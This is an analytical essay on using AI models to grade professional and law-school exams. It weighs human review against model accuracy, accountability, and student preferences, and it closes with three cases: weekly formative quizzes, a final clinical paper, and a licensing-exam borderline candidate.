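Compliance and appeals both depend on records. For each answer, the school needs to record the model's version, the prompt, the rubric, the model's original output, the reviewer's name and score, and whether the reviewer saw the model's score before giving their own. The school can't count on reproducing the model's score later.

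Schools may need to keep logs for more than six months. After the UK physicians' exam of September 2023, for example, the Federation of the Royal Colleges took well over a year to publish its figures on the wrong results. Data protection law does not let a school keep personal data indefinitely, so the school should set a deletion date after the last possible appeal.

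## The case for and against keeping a human in the loop in professional training

Outside the qualifications that Ofqual regulates, professional schools still have a good deal of freedom to decide how much of the marking a person does. People who want "a human in the loop" may have any of three arrangements in mind:

| Arrangement | What people read | Errors most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Human final decision | Every answer | Those the expert makes, or accepts from the model |
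| Human review on request | Answers that students challenge | False passes, because nobody appeals against a pass |
| Human supervision of the system | Samples, flagged answers and audit results | Those outside the samples and flags |

Most schools that have tried AI grading are still cautious. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a review of projects since 2022, reports that every grading project used AI to support faculty rather than replace them, mostly in practice or exploratory settings.

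At UT Southwestern, the Dallas medical school, AI has replaced more than 91% of the human grading in practical exams (OSCEs) since autumn 2023, and students get results in days instead of weeks. The system has assessed over 3,200 students, including in exams that count, according to *UTSW Pilot Surpasses 7,000 AI-Graded Encounters* from UT-REAL, the consortium that is taking it to other Texas schools. UT-REAL says that people review the weaker students first and send large gaps between human and AI scores to faculty. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a student who wrongly receives a high score is low on the list for review.

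### Arguments that depend on the model's accuracy

The most common argument for human marking is that a false pass endangers the public. This argument assumes that exam results predict safe practice and that human markers would pass fewer unsafe candidates than a model would.

Decent evidence supports the first assumption. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the US licensing scores of 1,744 physicians to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania who had one of five conditions, such as pneumonia or a stroke. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so this is roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In the UK, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors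 are predicted by poor performance* (2018) linked poor results in two postgraduate exams to later professional sanctions. Both findings are correlations, and the American sample contains only doctors who passed.

The second assumption is weaker. Most of the US licensing exam is multiple choice, so machines already mark most of the answers behind the Pennsylvania result. Current language models tend to overrate weak answers, which is a good reason to have people check work near the cut score. But if a model gave fewer false passes than expert graders, concern for patients would be a reason to use it.

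The argument also depends on how far below the pass mark a wrongly passed candidate should have scored. If the Pennsylvania trend continued below the pass mark and were causal, a candidate who fell short by a tenth of a standard deviation would account for about one extra death per 6,000 such patients, and one who fell short by two standard deviations would account for about 20 times as many. An exam body that cares mainly about patients should therefore worry more about large scoring errors than about errors of a single point.

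**Experts disagree and get tired.** In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, law professor Eric Posner argues against treating human marks as the standard. Each exam has a range of reasonable grades, he says, and fatigue and drift affect which one a student gets. When a professor and a model disagree, the professor may be wrong.

Some figures suggest that models already grade more reliably than the people they would replace. UT-REAL reports a kappa of 0.83 between its system and human graders, compared with 0.73 between the human graders themselves. Kubota and colleagues cite a study of 168 medical students' notes in which ChatGPT scored 1% of the checklist items incorrectly, compared with 7.2% for standardized patients, the actors who play patients in these exams.

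Those actors are not calibrated experts, though, and the Texas figures come from the system's developers. A better objection is that a consistent grader can make the same mistake every time, for example about non-native phrasing. Consistency is an advantage only if a school has checked for such errors.

**Human changes may do harm.** If a model is more accurate than any single reviewer, a reviewer who can freely overrule it will make the results worse. The small Brazilian experiment on classifying exam questions pointed this way. But a school can require more than one expert to agree before anyone changes a result. Suppose the model gets 5% of pass/fail decisions wrong, and that the experts mark blind and make independent errors:

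| Who can overrule the model | Wrong decisions if each expert errs 10% of the time | If each errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 5% |
| One expert | 10% | 20% |
| Two experts who agree | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Three experts who agree | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Two good experts cut the error rate by more than half, even though each is less accurate than the model. With weaker experts, it takes three to improve on the model. The gains would be smaller if the experts tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together. A very accurate model therefore weakens the case for a single reviewer much more than the case for a panel. But a panel is expensive, so a school could afford one only for selected results.

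**Experts notice dangers that the rubric leaves out.** Suppose a dental student's plan to remove a tooth earns 8 out of 10 under the rubric but doesn't include asking whether the patient takes blood thinners. If the rubric doesn't cover this omission, a grader who follows it strictly will award the 8. Posner makes the related point that a detailed rubric for a law exam limits the grader's judgement when a student writes something unexpected.

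Examiners could tell the model to flag anything dangerous, whether or not the rubric mentions it. A good model might do this more reliably than an expert marking their eightieth script. People would still have to decide whether an omission is serious enough to fail someone, because that depends on the profession's standards. But they could decide once, add the decision to the rubric and have every affected answer marked again. They would need to read the flagged answers and a random sample, but not necessarily every script.

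### Arguments that better accuracy would not settle

**Someone must answer for the decision.** Whoever passes or fails a candidate should be able to give reasons and face consequences if the decision was careless, and a model can do neither. In *AI in University Assessment* (2026), OpRaise, the UK project on marking degree assignments, reports that its advisory board members agreed that people must keep final authority over marks however much a university uses AI.

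This argument is partly convincing, but a person can be responsible for a mark without having read the script. The head of a hospital laboratory is responsible for thousands of blood tests that machines analyse. A named exam director who chose the model, set the audit rules and can withhold the results may be more accountable than a part-time reviewer who clicked "approve". But the director could not explain why one answer got a 5, so a school that relies on this kind of supervision also needs to offer expert review on request.

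Grading also shows professors what their students did and did not understand, a commenter argued on the Leiter Reports blog post *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025). The commenter was responding to Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who had written that the purpose of grading is simply to produce reliable, consistent evaluations.

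A model can summarize common mistakes, but a teacher who reads only the summary won't know what it left out. The teacher doesn't have to mark every script to find out. If 10% of students share a misconception, a random sample of 30 scripts has a 96% chance of including at least one of theirs. The commenter also conceded that a teacher doesn't need to grade 100 first-year exams for this purpose.

Marking also keeps staff practised at it, and a school needs that skill to audit a model. OpRaise warns that universities may find it hard to go back to human marking once they have moved staff and money elsewhere. Regular unaided marking would address much of this problem, provided the school protected it from budget cuts.

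**Students are owed the judgement of a member of their profession.** Copeland argues that students come to university partly for their instructors' expertise, and that feedback drafted by AI with little input from the instructor deprives them of it. Staff and students in OpRaise's focus groups described marking as part of a "social contract", in which students work hard and get the attention of someone who matters. One member of staff at Manchester Met objected that AI "doesn't take into account any of that relationship".

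For feedback on coursework this seems right. It is much less persuasive for final exams, because many schools hide students' names so that the relationship can't affect the mark. A bar exam candidate never meets the grader. Candidates in these exams could still claim that members of the profession should decide who joins it. Members do this when they write the questions, set the cut score and sign the licence, as well as when they mark. A clinical supervisor or an oral examiner may also give a student more recognition than an anonymous mark would.

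Human marking is slow and expensive. Critics of making it compulsory argue that the expense pushes schools towards multiple-choice tests, and that cheap, consistent scoring would let them ask more open questions and return feedback sooner. The pressure has grown in American medicine. UT-REAL notes that medical schools became responsible for assessing clinical skills when the national exam, USMLE Step 2 CS, ended.

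Feedback is the best part of this argument. In an ABA Journal interview, *Generative AI is now capable of grading law school exams* (2026), Schwarcz says that writing individual feedback takes him about a week, so he gives it only to first-year students. His earlier research found that students who received such feedback also did better in their other courses. With a model, students could take many practice exams and get feedback on each one.

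However, nearly all of this benefit comes from practice work, and schools can get it without letting a model decide who graduates. For final exams, a model could help a school afford more open questions, but only if the school spends the savings on them. Deborah Talmi, who leads OpRaise, told the University of Cambridge that automation could free academics to spend more time with students. Staff in the project's focus groups suspected that universities would cut jobs instead.

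Nominal oversight may be worse than none, because a reviewer who approves whatever the model suggests adds cost, leaves the errors in place and gives the impression that an expert has checked. The experiments on anchoring make this a serious objection to showing reviewers the model's score first. Schools can respond with blind marking and planted errors rather than by removing people. If a school can't afford a proper check of every script, it should say openly that a model marks most of them and have its experts check a smaller number.

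### The debate over law exams

Law professors have argued about these questions in unusual detail because several of them tested model grading on their own exams. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had a model regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from leading US law schools. With a detailed rubric, the model's scores correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93.

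If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.93 would put about 12% of the professor's top half in the model's bottom half. However, Posner, a co-author, says the agreement sometimes approached what a professor achieves when regrading the same exams later. Correlation also suits law schools better than licensing bodies. Many law schools grade on a curve, so a uniformly harsh model does no harm as long as it ranks students correctly. On a bar exam with a fixed cut score, the same harshness would fail people who should pass.

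The professors disagree about what to do with this result. In the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams* (2026), three of them take quite different positions:

- **Jack Graves** of Syracuse lets the model grade first and spot-checks its work. He gives it model answers and assignments he has already graded, and says he has found one outright hallucination in more than 1,000 interactions. He considers it more consistent than he is.
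- **Schwarcz** thinks professors should grade first and then use a model to look for discrepancies. His main reason is procedural fairness, since students expect a human grader and have not agreed to anything else. He also wants professors to disclose their use of AI.
- **Daniel Linna** of Northwestern wants law schools to move past rules that prohibit AI or require disclosure, because the tools are now part of so much other software. He does not use AI to grade.

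Graves's record is encouraging, but hallucinations are only one kind of error, and the easiest to recognise. A score that is two points too high looks like any other score, so spot checks will find few such errors unless he marks the sample without seeing the model's scores.

Schwarcz's fairness argument would hold even if the model were perfect, but it depends on what students expect. The argument would be much weaker if a school announced the change before students enrolled, but it would still apply because, as Schwarcz points out, students can't easily refuse their own professor's methods. Linna's position is hardest to defend for final grades. Using a spelling checker may not require disclosure, but a student deciding whether to appeal needs to know who or what produced the mark.

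Posner expects AI grading to be more consistent and therefore fairer and more legitimate, but he too sees it as a supplement for now. According to the paper's conclusion, reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025), some law schools have long required professors to grade exams personally, and it is unclear whether a machine's grades would meet that requirement.

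### What students and staff want

Students mostly accept AI for practice and want a person to decide results that count. Yildirim-Erbasli, Ilgun Dibek and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?*, surveyed 93 undergraduates in Edmonton, Canada, 70 of whom were studying psychology:

| Type of work | Human score and feedback | AI score and feedback | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
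| Final paper worth 40% of the grade | 76 | 4 | 13 |
| Short ungraded task | 42 | 22 | 29 |

Even for ungraded work, human marking was the most popular choice. Only 50 students chose it for a paper that came with a right of appeal. The chance of a human review may reassure some students, though the scenarios could have differed in other ways. Almost all the students (88) wanted to be able to opt in or out of AI grading.

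Students may still prefer human graders after experiencing AI grading. Yildirim-Erbasli and colleagues cite a psychology course in which ChatGPT graded four quizzes. About three-quarters of the students found its feedback helpful, but only 35% thought the grading was fair and 92% preferred an instructor. In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), students rated AI grading of their projects as fair, yet 60% thought teaching assistants' feedback was fairer. The AI had given them higher grades, so their preference was evidently not just a wish for better marks.

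Students' views may also depend on what they are used to. Some respondents in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) wanted a person to verify any grade that counted, but staff on their course already checked automated exam grades. However, in *Saudi Medical Students' Perceptions and Attitudes of Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), medical students who considered AI fairer and more objective than human tutors favoured its use in their education.

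OpRaise's focus groups give the fullest account of the reasons, although they included only 14 staff and 11 students. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Participants could hardly tell human from AI feedback when both were the same length, so their objection was not mainly to the quality of the comments. They also tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers that they would not accept from AI.

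Trust between staff, students and universities was already low, and the prospect of AI marking lowered it further. Some participants thought people would be more comfortable with a "specialised marking tool" than with "AI marking". A university that used the first name to avoid saying "AI" would probably lose more trust when students found out the tool was AI.

These attitudes are a good reason to consult students and introduce changes slowly, but they are not evidence about how accurate the grading is. They also leave out the views of patients and clients, who have the most to lose when an unqualified student passes.

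### Three cases

Human supervision is enough for weekly formative quizzes. The marks don't count, students benefit from a quick reply, and a wrong score does little lasting harm if they can question it. The main danger is that the model approves an unsafe treatment and the student remembers it, so a teacher should read a sample each week and correct any such mistake in front of the whole class. Reading the sample also preserves much of what teachers learn from marking. More oversight is needed if students must pass a quiz to continue a course. Graves imagines a test of this kind run by a bot, with unlimited attempts and a right to protest. It would no longer be purely formative, and a person should review anyone who repeatedly fails it.

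With current models, an expert should decide the result of a final clinical paper, because the paper affects graduation, the rubric may not cover unsafe reasoning, and students strongly prefer a human marker. Reviewing results only on request would not correct false passes. The expert should mark first and then use the model as a check, in the order Schwarcz recommends.

If a model later proved more accurate than the school's examiners on that exam paper, the main reason for examiners to keep reading every script would be that students had been promised it. A school could then reasonably have examiners supervise the model instead. Experts would blind-mark scripts near the cut score and check a random sample that includes high marks, and any student who asked would get a full review. The school should tell students about the change before the course starts.

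Suppose a candidate finishes a licensing exam one point below the cut score. Public safety is a fairly weak reason for human review, since one point is little evidence of how the candidate will treat patients. Fairness and accountability are better reasons. Two experts should regrade the written answers blind, and the same rule should apply to candidates just above the cut score. A named official should be responsible for the result. The experts should not know that the candidate is borderline, because sympathy may lead them to relax the standard.

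A more accurate model could eventually do most of this regrading, though the official would still have to explain the decision. But regrading cannremove the doubt that comes from the choice of questions. If the exam body can afford to add a few questions or practical stations, it would learn more from them than from regrading the old answers.
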